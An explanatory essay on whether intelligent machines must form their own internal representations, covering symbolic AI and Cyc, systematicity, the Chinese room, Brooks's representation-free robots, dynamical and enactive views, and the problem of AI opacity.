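# Must an Intelligent Machine Form Its Own Internal Representations, and Can We Understand It If It Does?

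## What internal representations and black boxes are

An internal representation is a state inside a system that carries information about the world beyond what the system's sensors currently show, and that can be wrong. AI researchers have argued for decades over whether an intelligent machine needs such states and where they should come from. Some think people can write them into the machine. Others think a machine can do without them by reacting directly to what it senses. Still others think the machine must form its own through training or simulated evolution.

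Machines of that last sort, chiefly neural networks and evolved programs, tend to be black boxes, meaning that people can observe the inputs and outputs but do not understand how the machine turns one into the other. The argument about what makes a machine intelligent therefore leads to a second one, about whether people could understand such a machine and how much it matters if they can't. Ambiguous words, especially "representation", confuse both arguments.

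### Two meanings of "representation"

In machine learning, a representation is a re-encoding of input data. For example, a program that sorts photographs may turn each one from a grid of perhaps a million brightness values into a list of a few hundred numbers that makes sorting easier. In cognitive science, the word means an internal stand-in for something in the world, which can persist when the thing is out of sight. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018) compared the two usages in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* and adopted the second. The dispute over intelligent machines also mostly concerns the second, although people often cite evidence about the first.

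A digital camera has representations only in the machine-learning sense, if it has any. Its chip maps patterns of light one-to-one onto patterns of internal states, so the sensor input fully determines its internal state. By contrast, suppose a robot sees its charging dock, turns a corner, and later drives back. While the robot is around the corner, its sensors can't detect the dock, but some internal state still encodes the dock's location and will steer the wheels.

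A photograph on a memory card also outlasts its scene, so persistence can't be the whole difference between the camera and the robot. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), who use the camera as their contrast case in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, point to what the system does with the information. The stored picture doesn't affect how the camera later behaves, and the camera stores whatever falls on the chip, relevant or not, while what the robot keeps depends on its goals. They turned this idea into a measure, R, which is the amount of information, in bits, that internal states carry about the environment beyond what the current sensor readings provide.

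Now suppose somebody moves the dock while the robot is away. The robot drives to the old spot. Its internal state misrepresented the world, and Marstaller and colleagues treat this possibility as a mark of representation, because on their account information in the sensors always correlates truthfully with the environment. (That is an idealisation. Real sensors are noisy, and Hintze and colleagues later tested their own networks with random sensor readings.)

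Philosophers often go further and regard the capacity for error as essential to representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The viewer's CAT representation is in error because its target is the paper but its content is cats. If such a mismatch were impossible, the representation would apply correctly to anything that triggered it, including paper, and there would be no reason to say it was about cats.

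A network that labels still images is hard to classify. The current picture completely determines its activity, as with the camera, so it fails one test for an internal representation. But it can mislabel crumpled paper as a cat, so it seems to pass the other. People who disagree about whether it represents anything may be applying different tests.

### Symbols and distributed representations

A symbol is a discrete token, such as CAT, that a program manipulates by explicit rules. Given the rule "every CAT is an ANIMAL" and the entry "Felix is a CAT", the program adds the entry "Felix is an ANIMAL". The program would work just as well if the programmer had typed G0047 everywhere in place of CAT. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how such tokens could have a meaning that does not come from the people who read them.

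Neural networks can encode concepts in a similarly tidy way, with one computing unit standing for each entity. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call this a local representation in *Distributed Representations*, and grant that it is easy to understand because the network's physical structure mirrors the structure of the knowledge in it. In a distributed representation, many units share the encoding of each concept, and each unit helps encode several concepts. Ten on-off units can represent ten things under a local scheme, but they have 1,024 possible patterns of activity. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, people often consider distributed representations characteristic of neural-network research and local ones characteristic of the older symbolic approach.

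Besides being economical, overlapping patterns help a network generalise. If the patterns for cats and dogs overlap, changing the network to encode a new fact about cats also changes how it responds to dogs, so it generalises automatically. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* describes this advantage and also addresses where the patterns come from. Earlier demonstrations had relied on an experimenter to choose similar patterns for similar concepts. The paper's network learned its own patterns from a set of propositions that used the concepts.

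A distributed representation can be either supplied or self-made. In a supplied representation, people wrote in the categories and format, which can include a distributed code. In a self-made representation, the categories arose through the system's own training or evolution, and each concept may still have its own unit. The term "distributed" is also used a little loosely. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes two meanings, composition and superposition. Roughly, composition means that a pattern combines separate parts that each stand for one property, such as red and round, while superposition means that several properties overlap in the same units.

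### Training and evolution

A neural network consists of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes on a transformed sum. Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function scores how far the output is from the desired one, and calculus gives the slope of that score for each weight. Gradient descent then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The new weight is w − η·∂L/∂w, where w is the old weight, L is the loss and η is the step size. For example, if a network has a single weight of 1, an input of 2 and a desired output of 6, it outputs 2, so the squared error is 16 and the slope is −16. With a step size of 0.1, the weight becomes 2.6 and the output 5.2. After another step the weight is 2.92, approaching 3, a value no one entered by hand. Large networks do this for billions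 of weights at once, using backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates the slopes from the output layer back to the input. Zednik (2019) observes in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the learning environment, but do not typically decide the weights, and in that sense do not wholly determine how the system solves its problem.

An evolutionary algorithm needs only a score, not slopes. Hintze and colleagues evolved populations of 100 "Markov brains", which are networks of small logic gates that read from and write to shared binary nodes. A genome, at first a random string of 5,000 sites, encoded the gates and their wiring. Each brain steered a simulated agent through 64 starting situations. A correct action multiplied its score by 1.05 and a mistake divided it by 1.05, so a brain with one mistake scored about 9 percent below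 a perfect one. Brains with higher scores were more likely to have their genomes copied into the next generation. The copying included deliberate errors. Every site had a 0.5 percent chance of mutating, or about 25 mutations in a genome of the starting length, and in about every copy, stretches of a few hundred sites were lost or duplicated. The process ran for 10,000 generations. The experimenters wrote the scoring rule and supplied the types of gate, but nobody designed the resulting circuits.

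### Two readings of "genuine intelligence"

The claim that only a machine with its own representations would be genuinely intelligent may be about competence, the ability to handle tasks unlike any the machine has met before. Or it may be about meaning, in the sense that the machine's states are about something for the machine itself, even if no person interprets them. A critic who accepts that a program solves unfamiliar problems, but objects that it only shuffles numbers that mean something to its users, has switched from competence to meaning, and the two sides can then argue for a long time without contradicting each other.

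Researchers can test a machine's competence by giving it problems that its training did not include, changing the conditions under which it works, or comparing machines that differ only in whether they keep internal representations. Mathematical proofs can also help if they show that no system without some kind of internal state could perform a given range of tasks.

Test scores are much less informative on the second reading, because two systems might score alike while only one of them had states with a meaning of their own. Philosophers call this kind of meaning original intentionality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as aboutness that does not derive from other aboutness. A road sign, by contrast, gets its meaning from the people who put it up. One's theory of content determines what would count as evidence that a machine's states are different. Teleological theories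 hold that a state's content depends at least partly on functions, which in turn depend on what past selection favoured. In some versions, learning can play the role of natural selection. Someone who accepts such a theory will want to know how a state arose and what it does inside the system, and researchers can investigate both.

Even so, functions can explain original intentionality without circularity only if the selection behind them does not rest on anyone's intentions. An experimenter's scoring rule looks very much like an intention, so a strict reader of the theory could deny that Markov brains, or networks trained on a loss function that engineers picked, have any meaning beyond what they derive from their makers. A more relaxed reader could reply that the makers chose the goal, but chance and selection produced the states. No experiment decides between these two readings. Teleological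 theories also don't usually try to explain how anyone grasps a meaning or is conscious of it, which is what some people have in mind when they say "mean something to the system".

### Opaque to whom?

The most influential definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is essentially opaque to someone whose nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity is therefore relative to a person and a time, and a process may stop being opaque to someone who learns more about it.

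Zednik applies the definition to a system that estimates the risk of a loan. The bank teller who operates it needs to know what kinds of data go in and which output to pass on, while the engineer who repairs it needs to know the variables in between. The engineer needs more than a list of weights. Engineers generally have that list already and are often the first to ask for an explanation. The weights interact in ways that cannot be followed step by step, and many networks form higher-level representations that do not correspond to individual weights. Zednik argues that knowing those representations would explain more than the weights do.

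Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds Humphreys's wording unclear because it leaves open which elements are relevant and what it takes to know them. If we divide a simulation into a few large steps, a scientist may well know them all, so the simulation is not opaque. If we divide it into single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that it is difficult for humans to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. His proposal is about simulations only, but it suits neural networks rather well, since a developer can know every number in a network without knowing why it produced a loan refusal. It also makes opacity a matter of degree, whereas under Humphreys's definition a method is either opaque or not.

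Humphreys later adapted his account to deep networks under the name "representational opacity". According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), the term covers both missing details of how training updates the network and researchers' inability to tell how the finished model represents the phenomenon of interest. This inability reflects what researchers have managed so far, and better methods could remove it.

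People may also be ignorant of how a system works because its owner keeps it secret. In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished this kind of opacity from two others. *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises her three kinds as intentional concealment, technical illiteracy, and a "cognitive mismatch" between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and the way people reason and assign meanings. The border between illiteracy and mismatch is not sharp. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that even a fully competent expert may fail to understand a model in practice because it has too many connections for a person to go through.

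Burrell separated the kinds of opacity because they call for different remedies, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies this point to AI governance. Disclosure addresses secrecy and training addresses illiteracy, but neither does much about a mismatch. Suppose a court ordered a lender to hand over its loan-scoring model. If the model were a short list of rules, disclosure would be enough. If it were a large neural network, the court's experts could use its millions of numbers to recompute any applicant's score, but they might still be unable to tell the applicant why it was low.

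## The view that people can supply the representations

From the mid-1950s until the 1990s, most AI researchers tried to build intelligent programs by writing symbols and rules into them. People already know a great deal that they can put into words, so it seemed wasteful to make a machine rediscover it. The people who wrote the symbols could also read them. This approach was based on a theory that intelligence, in people as well as machines, consists in manipulating symbols.

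### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon (1976), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, state the theory as follows: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." Such a system contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and joins them into structures called expressions. It also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. If a robot stores the entry DOCK AT (4, 7) and uses it to drive to its charger, the entry designates the dock. An expression can also designate a process, such as a parking routine, and the system interprets such an expression by carrying out the process.

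Newell and Simon used "necessary" to mean that any system with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. They used "sufficient" to mean that somebody could organise any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence. An ordinary computer roughly meets their definition, but not every program makes it intelligent, and the hypothesis doesn't specify what organisation would.

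They compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease and stressed that it could be false. As evidence of sufficiency, they cited two decades of programs, including chess programs that had progressed from playing legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. Their evidence of necessity came from psychology. Many mechanisms in their General Problem Solver, an early program meant to work across many kinds of problem, came from records of people thinking aloud, though these records cover only the thinking people can report. They also argued that nobody had a rival theory specific enough to program, which was fair in 1976, though neural networks have since become one.

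A looser reading makes the hypothesis hard to refute. *Physical symbol system* explains that if the 0s and 1s in a computer's memory count as symbols, the hypothesis means only that intelligence can run on digital hardware. A neural network on an ordinary computer would then confirm it. Newell and Simon intended a stronger claim, about symbols that designate things. They observed that early theorists of computation had treated data as strings of digits, and that designating symbols arrived only with the programming methods of the mid-1950s.

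### A deduction that anyone can check

Suppose a person sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, use this question to show how a program can reason from hand-written rules. (Doug Lenat was the computer scientist behind Cyc, the largest attempt to write common sense into a machine, and Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a critic of language models.) People first translate each rule into logic. "People love their children" becomes ∀x ∀y ((person(x) ∧ parent(x, y)) → loves(x, y)), meaning that x loves y whenever x is a person and is y's parent. Six such rules are enough:

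| Step | New conclusion | Rule or earlier step behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The girl is the watcher's child | Daughters are children |
| 2 | The watcher loves the girl | People love their children; step 1 |
| 3 | The girl has achieved something significant | A first step is a significant achievement |
| 4 | The watcher knows that the girl walked | Whoever sees an event knows who did what |
| 5 | The watcher is happy | Learning of a loved one's significant achievement makes people happy; steps 2, 3 and 4 |
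| 6 | The watcher is smiling | Happy people smile; step 5 |

The program in their example works in the opposite direction. It assumes that the watcher is not smiling and combines rules until it reaches a contradiction. Either way, the steps themselves explain the conclusion.

Anyone who reads the chain closely will find a gap in it. The rule behind step 4 implies that the watcher knows who walked, but not that the watcher knows it was the first time. A father who wrongly believed that his daughter had walked yesterday might not be as delighted. Step 5 therefore needs another rule, which a programmer can add without changing anything else.

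The rules are also true only by default, since a parent may be too tired to smile. Lenat and Marcus therefore call the result a strong argument, not a proof, and warn that errors can arise in long chains. If each of a hundred steps held 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 37 percent of the time. Inspecting every step helps people find where the reasoning went wrong, but it doesn't make the conclusion reliable.

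### The argument from systematicity

The rule about parents works for any x and y because the program can put different people into the same slots. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that human thought must have this kind of structure too. They were criticizing connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks.

They began with language. Any native speaker of English who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised an enormous phrase book could easily know one sentence and not the other, because it is possible to learn one page without learning the next. Native speakers build sentences from parts. If "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" is a transitive verb, then anyone who has mastered the pattern can form "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves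 John" and "the girl loves the girl".

Fodor and Pylyshyn then applied the same reasoning to thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They said the best explanation is that the two thoughts contain the same parts in a different arrangement, so thoughts are structured like sentences. They expected the same of animals, though they offered this as a bet rather than an experimental result. If you can teach an animal to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, you should also be able to teach it to pick the reverse.

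Suppose a network has one feature for John-as-lover and another for the-girl-as-beloved. Nothing connects John-as-lover with John-as-beloved, so the network could represent the thought that John loves the girl without being able to represent the thought that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could avoid this problem by implementing a symbol system, much as a computer implements a program in transistors. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma, in which networks either can't explain systematicity and so are inadequate as a theory of the mind's architecture, or explain it by implementing a language of thought and so are no alternative to one.

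Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the argument wrongly assumes that connectionists do without structured representations, when many had tried to build them into networks. According to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), quite a few models had by then tried to answer the challenge, but it was generally unclear whether they had succeeded. Symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. A programmer could write a grammar that allowed "John" only before the verb, and the program would be as lopsided as the phrase book. Symbols explain systematicity only when combined with rules general enough to cover every noun.

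Even if Fodor and Pylyshyn are right about the form of representations, their argument doesn't establish where those representations come from. Nobody programs children, and a trained network might also arrive at structured representations by itself. An evolved machine could likewise satisfy Newell and Simon's hypothesis. Whether people can write down enough of what an intelligent machine needs is a separate, practical question, which Lenat worked on for about four decades.

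### Cyc

Lenat and Mary Shepherd started Cyc in 1984. Lenat (1995) explains in *CYC* that a program can't learn much from reading unless it already has the common sense to understand what it reads, and that they wanted to break this deadlock. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same, so a reader has to know something about police and demonstrators to tell who "they" are. Lenat planned to write about a million general statements by hand and then, from the mid-1990s, let the system gain more knowledge through reading and machine learning.

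The statements were too obvious for any encyclopedia, such as that you have to be awake to eat. Another was that if you cut a lump of peanut butter in half, each half is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. To find more, Cyc's staff looked in ordinary texts for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. They made each statement as general as they could. Under one rule based on the Linnaean classification, for example, Cyc assumed that two kinds of living thing don't overlap unless one is a subtype of the other. This replaced on the order of a hundred million separate rules, such as that no moose is a mouse.

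Most of Cyc's statements have exceptions, and some conflict with others. Cyc's designers therefore assigned statements to contexts, so that Jedi exist in the Star Wars context but not in the real-world one. They also had Cyc collect arguments for and against each answer and prefer more specific arguments. In Lenat and Marcus's example, most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc concludes that he speaks mainly Basque at home, because the argument based on his city is more specific than the one based on his country.

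Speed was a harder problem. A logical language that can express almost anything people say is very slow to reason in, so Cyc's engineers had to supply methods of reasoning as well as facts. They added special-purpose reasoners, about 20 by 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023, many of which keep a duplicate of the knowledge they use in their own format. One handles chains of location, and another recognises quadratic equations. The team kept a general theorem prover as a last resort, but switched it off roughly a decade before 2023, after noticing that more than a million queries in a row had timed out on it. Lenat had already said in 1995 that Cyc gave up completeness of inference, which means it may fail to reach a conclusion that follows from its rules.

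By 1995, 100 person-years of work on Cyc had produced about a million hand-written statements. By 2023, the totals were 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of statements. *Obituary for Cyc* (mjtsai, 2025) quotes the summary of an essay by Yuxi Liu, who went through the project's archives and puts the totals at about 30 million statements and $200 million. Average output was therefore about 10,000 statements per person-year in the first decade and 15,000 over the whole project. The comparison is rough, since Lenat thought the exact count unimportant, but if machine learning had taken over as planned, output per person should have risen far more.

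Cyc did find uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window". The system was supposed to find candidates for clinical studies and show the reasoning behind each choice. In another project with the clinic, Cyc searched for causal chains that might explain statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases. These chains often led to further predictions that researchers could check in the patient database, such as a slightly raised vitamin D level.

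Liu nevertheless concludes that Cyc failed as an attempt to build general intelligence, and that seems right. Even Lenat and Marcus, who defend Cyc, concede that its knowledge is often not deep or broad enough, its command of language not good enough and its reasoning not fast enough. It's less clear that the failure refutes the whole approach. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls Cyc's reception outside its own company "lukewarm" and suggests that the closed system may be one reason. Few outsiders could build on it, so nobody knows what an open project of the same size would have achieved.

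### Curated knowledge beside language models

Lenat and Marcus argued that a trustworthy general AI would need both a language model and something like Cyc, and no longer claimed that supplied knowledge was enough. A language model brings fluency and breadth, while a symbolic system could check its statements, derive consequences from them and record where each piece of knowledge came from. The symbolic system could also generate training text containing millions of commonplace truths that people rarely bother to write down, such as the fact that people believe cats can breathe.

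Some of their evidence consisted of specific errors. One chatbot told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies in it. Such examples date quickly, and these come from 2023 systems. Their argument about auditing has held up better. A doctor who has to justify a treatment needs to know what the recommendation is based on, even if the system that made it is usually right.

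After Lenat's death in 2023, Marcus restated the position in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*. He doesn't expect Cyc to replace language models, but insists that what Lenat attempted "still must be done". *Building Trustworthy AI* made the same argument in 2025. It maintains that language models are still brittle and that AI still lacks robustness, and it proposes commonsense reasoning as a remedy, though it describes Cyc itself as proprietary and complex. This view is more modest than the one Newell and Simon's hypothesis had encouraged, since it relies on supplied symbols to make the machine trustworthy and leaves much of the rest to training. Systems that pair a network with a formal language, such as one for mathematical proofs, already divide the work in a similar way.

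### The labour of writing knowledge down

The obvious objection to supplying representations by hand is that the work never ends. In Nautilus, David Auerbach gives the example of the statement "Cats have four legs". Some cats have lost a leg, and an occasional mutant may have five, so the rule needs exceptions, which add up to what he calls a "snowballing programming burden". Lenat answered that people need to write only a fraction of what the system can infer. From tens of millions of statements, Cyc could derive trillions of trillions more, such as how many thumbs one of Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmothers had. But inference doesn't help with a question for which nobody wrote the relevant rule, and Lenat and Marcus admit that Cyc often lacked the breadth it needed.

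Their other answer was to let language models draft the statements. When Cyc's team asked GPT-3, an early large model, to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into Cyc's language, the result looked impressive at first, but it meant that the date had touched the object. They still thought that correcting such drafts might take less work than starting from nothing, and later models may well make fewer mistakes. But this changes the view, because if a trained network proposes the knowledge and people only check it, people no longer supply all of the representations.

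Some knowledge can't be supplied this way at all. Lenat and Marcus remark in passing that English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. A household robot would need both kinds of knowledge, unlike a system that answers questions about insurance.

### The Chinese room and symbol grounding

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle raised a different objection that would apply even if Cyc had worked perfectly. He imagined himself in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters, which he can tell apart only by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer does nothing more than he does in the room, and that running a program therefore can't by itself produce understanding.

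Defenders of AI replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand. Others proposed putting the program in a robot with cameras and limbs. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach him as more meaningless characters. Neither exchange settled the matter, partly because the two sides disagreed about whether a system could understand something without the man inside it being able to tell. Either way, the argument doesn't favour self-made representations, because the rulebook could just as well tell Searle how to multiply the weights of a trained network.

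In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad drew a narrower problem from this, which he named the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary entirely in Chinese would find that every definition leads to more characters they don't know. Similarly, Cyc's rule that horses have heads connects the token HORSE with the token HEAD, and further rules connect these with more tokens. English speakers can understand the rules because they already know what a horse is. Language models learn largely from text, so people have raised the same worry about them.

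Newell and Simon's definition of designation offers a partial answer. DOCK means something to the robot that drives to the dock, whether or not anybody reads the entry. A program that only answers typed questions does not interact with horses in this way. To connect HORSE with horses, someone would have to give the program sensors and a way to recognise a horse, and people are bad at writing down how they recognise one. Harnad's own solution was a hybrid system that would ground its elementary symbols in an ability to sort and identify things from sensory input. It could then combine these symbols to form others, so that "zebra" might mean a horse with stripes. He suggested neural networks as a natural way to learn the elementary categories. People could still supply the definition of a zebra, but the machine would have to learn for itself what horses and stripes look like.

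## The view that intelligence needs no internal representations

Cyc's programmers and Harnad disagreed about where a machine should get its representations, but they agreed that it needs them. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged this in a 1991 paper, "Intelligence without representation". He argued that robots do better without a model of the world, and he had working robots to support this. But his claim was narrower than his title. He called representation "the wrong unit of abstraction in building the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems", which leaves open whether the other parts need it. Some philosophers have gone further and denied that even human thinking depends on internal representations.

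### Brooks's argument against world models

The robots that Brooks was reacting against worked in stages. Shakey, which a team at the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s, turned a camera image into a symbolic description of the room, used the description to find a plan, and then carried out the plan. Each stage worked only from the previous stage's output, so a mistake in the description could ruin the plan. If somebody moved a block in the meantime, the plan was out of date before the robot set off.

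Brooks also thought that the designers of such systems had done the hard part themselves. Suppose a program has to help a hungry person in a room with a chair and some bananas that hang out of reach. The program contains the statements that people can sit and stand on chairs, so it soon concludes that the person should stand on the chair. A robot in a real room would instead receive patches of light and shade from its camera. It would have to pick out the chair, perhaps with a coat over its back, and ignore the chair's colour and age. Brooks regarded this kind of abstraction as the essence of intelligence, and the researchers had done it before the program ran. They had also done it in human terms, which might not suit a robot that senses the world by sonar.

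His other main argument came from evolution. By his dates, evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, but only about 450 million more to get to people who can write. He inferred that reasoning and language are fairly simple once a creature can move around, sense its surroundings and survive. This is suggestive at best, since the time evolution took to produce something is a poor measure of how hard it would be to build. *Intelligence without Reason*, another of Brooks's 1991 papers, makes a more modest argument that is easier to accept. Human intelligence had precursors, other animals still have much of what it was built on, and studying them may show how higher thought could be organised.

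Brooks wanted to build complete creatures, however simple, because he believed that researchers understood human-level intelligence too poorly to divide it into the right parts. A retrospective, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes his complaint that AI had retreated into "specialized subproblems" in the hope that the pieces would one day fit together.

In a 1990 paper, Rodney Brooks summed up the alternative to internal representations in the slogan that the world is its own best model. A stored map of an office is wrong as soon as someone moves a desk, and it leaves out whatever the mapmaker considered unimportant. The office itself is always current and complete, so a robot that senses it often enough doesn't need the map. This approach depends on the robot being able to sense what matters when it matters.

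### Avoid, wander, explore

Brooks built his robots' control systems in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and produced a complete behaviour. He called this a subsumption architecture. A higher layer can override signals in a lower one, which otherwise keeps working as if the higher layer did not exist. The layers consist of finite state machines, simple modules that each have a few possible states and pass numbers to one another along fixed wires. The modules share no memory, and no central program controls them. Brooks tested each layer on the real robot before he added the next.

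His first robot of this kind, Allen, had three layers. The lowest made it avoid things. Once a second, a ring of twelve sonar sensors measured the distance to nearby objects. One module stopped the robot if anything was dead ahead. Another treated every echo as a push away from the object, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance. If the combined push exceeded a threshold, Allen turned in the direction of that push and drove off. With only this layer running, it sat still in the middle of an empty room, moved away from anyone who walked up to it, and halted if it was about to back into something.

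The second layer made Allen wander. Every ten seconds or so, a module chose a random heading and treated it as a pull. Another module added this pull to the pushes from the sonar. The result replaced the lower layer's steering command, so Allen moved roughly in that direction while curving around obstacles.

The third layer made Allen explore. When the robot was idle, this layer blocked the wandering and picked out distant open space. It then added a heading towards that space to the sum of pushes and pulls, so the robot still avoided obstacles on the way. Avoiding them took the robot off course, so one module tracked its actual movement and another corrected the heading until it arrived.

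A later robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from people's desks, and its modules hardly communicated. The module that found cans drove the robot until one was in front of the arm, but sent the arm no message. The arm started to move when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers. The hand also closed if a person put a can into it, and this didn't disrupt Herbert because it had no plan.

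Allen still had some representations. While it drove around an obstacle, the third layer stored a destination and an estimate of how far the robot had come, neither of which appeared in the current sonar readings. If the wheels slipped, the estimate would be wrong. By the standard that counts the memory of a charging dock as a representation, these states are representations too, although very simple ones. Brooks anticipated this objection and replied that a number in his robots has no meaning until one looks at the modules that send and receive it, and that the robots contain no variables to fill in and no rules to match. He conceded that someone could call the arrangement an implicit representation, but he disliked the label. He was mainly arguing against a central model made of symbols, and Allen shows that a robot can get around an office without one.

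### The governor on a steam engine

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used an eighteenth-century device as an example. A steam engine that drives a mill should run at a steady speed, even though the steam pressure and the load keep changing. A programmer might write a loop that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how far to move the throttle and moves it. James Watt instead geared a spindle to the engine and hinged two weighted arms to it. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage closes the throttle. When it slows down, the arms drop and the throttle opens.

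If θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω is the engine's speed, the arms obey

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r(dθ/dt)

where n is the gear ratio, l the length of the arms, g the acceleration due to gravity and r the friction at the hinges. The first term drives the arms outwards, the second pulls them down, and the third damps their motion. The arms can rest at an angle only where the first two terms cancel out, which for a raised arm means cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). With arms half a metre long, a spindle that turns once a second holds them at about 60 degrees. At 0.8 turns a second they settle at about 39 degrees, and below about 0.7 they hang straight down.

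That calculation treats ω as fixed. In a running engine, the angle sets the throttle, the throttle changes the speed, and the speed changes the angle, all at the same time. Van Gelder argued that this process contains no separate steps that could count as computations, and that "standing for" is too simple a relation to describe how the arms and the engine affect each other. He proposed that cognition might work the same way.

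The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms stands for the engine's speed, because it carries information about the speed and the throttle uses that information. Van Gelder had pointed out that the angle matches the speed only after the arms have settled. If anything, this seems to support Bechtel, since an angle that lags behind the speed sometimes misrepresents it. But the arms are a poor example of an *internal* representation, because they are the engine's speed sensor and retain almost no trace of an earlier speed once the speed has changed.

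A system that can be described with continuous equations may still use symbols. The voltages in a computer chip obey differential equations, yet the chip runs a program. Van Gelder's example therefore proves that good control doesn't require symbols, but it can't prove the same about thinking.

*The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (van Gelder, 1998) presents the claim that cognitive agents are dynamical systems as an open empirical hypothesis. It offers this claim as a rival to Newell and Simon's hypothesis about symbols, and calls it a "law of qualitative structure", the term they had used for their own. Other dynamicists kept more of the traditional vocabulary. *Explanation, Representation and the Dynamical Hypothesis* (2001) accepts that psychologists can't do without talk of representations. But in response to the kind of argument that Fodor and Pylyshyn had made from systematicity,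 it denies that orderly patterns in intelligent behaviour show that the brain contains anything like the symbol structures in a program. It suggests instead that the structures of language are targets towards which individual brains develop.

### Skilled coping

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been attacking symbolic AI since the 1960s, drawing on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Brooks noticed the resemblance, but said his reasons were purely engineering ones. Dreyfus argued that no list of facts and rules could capture a person's sense of what matters in a situation. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road brakes because a child may run after it, but has less reason to brake beside a golf course. A rule about braking therefore needs exceptions, like the statement that cats have four legs, and the program then needs further rules about when each exception applies, and so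 on. People don't get stuck in this regress, so Dreyfus concluded that they don't begin with a list of facts.

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, thought that the way people acquire skills supports this view. A learner driver changes gear at a certain speed because the instructor said to, while an experienced driver does it without thinking of a rule. On their account, experts respond directly to the situation and fall back on rules mainly when something goes wrong.

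To test the idea, they had Julio Kaplan, an international master at chess, play at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This is decent evidence that strong chess does not require conscious calculation, at least for such a player, but it doesn't show much about what happened in his brain outside his awareness. He could also see the position on the board. In blindfold chess, a player has to keep track of the pieces without seeing them, which is much harder to explain as a direct response to the situation.

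Dreyfus didn't think Brooks had solved the problem either. In 2007 he complained that Brooks's robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings, not to context or to changes in what those features meant.

### Whether a body makes the difference

Enactive theorists hold that cognition is a living creature's activity in its environment, not the building of an inner picture of that environment. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin proposed a radical version in 2013. They pointed out that one thing can carry information about another, as tree rings carry information about a tree's age, without being true or false. They concluded that basic perception and action involve no content, and that content comes only with language and shared practices.

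In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue that a robot's sensors and motors do not put its program in contact with the world. They build on Searle's answer to the robot reply and on recent work by Alexander Lerchner. A sensor turns light or pressure into a voltage, a converter that someone has calibrated turns the voltage into numbers, and the program deals only with those numbers. An eye also converts light into electrical pulses for the brain, so conversion alone can't be the problem. Bishop and Nasuto put more weight on the fact that organisms maintain and organise themselves through metabolism, and they allow that an artificial system might one day have the right physical organisation. Their argument is about consciousness, so even if they're right, a robot without metabolism might still be good at tasks such as finding its charging dock.

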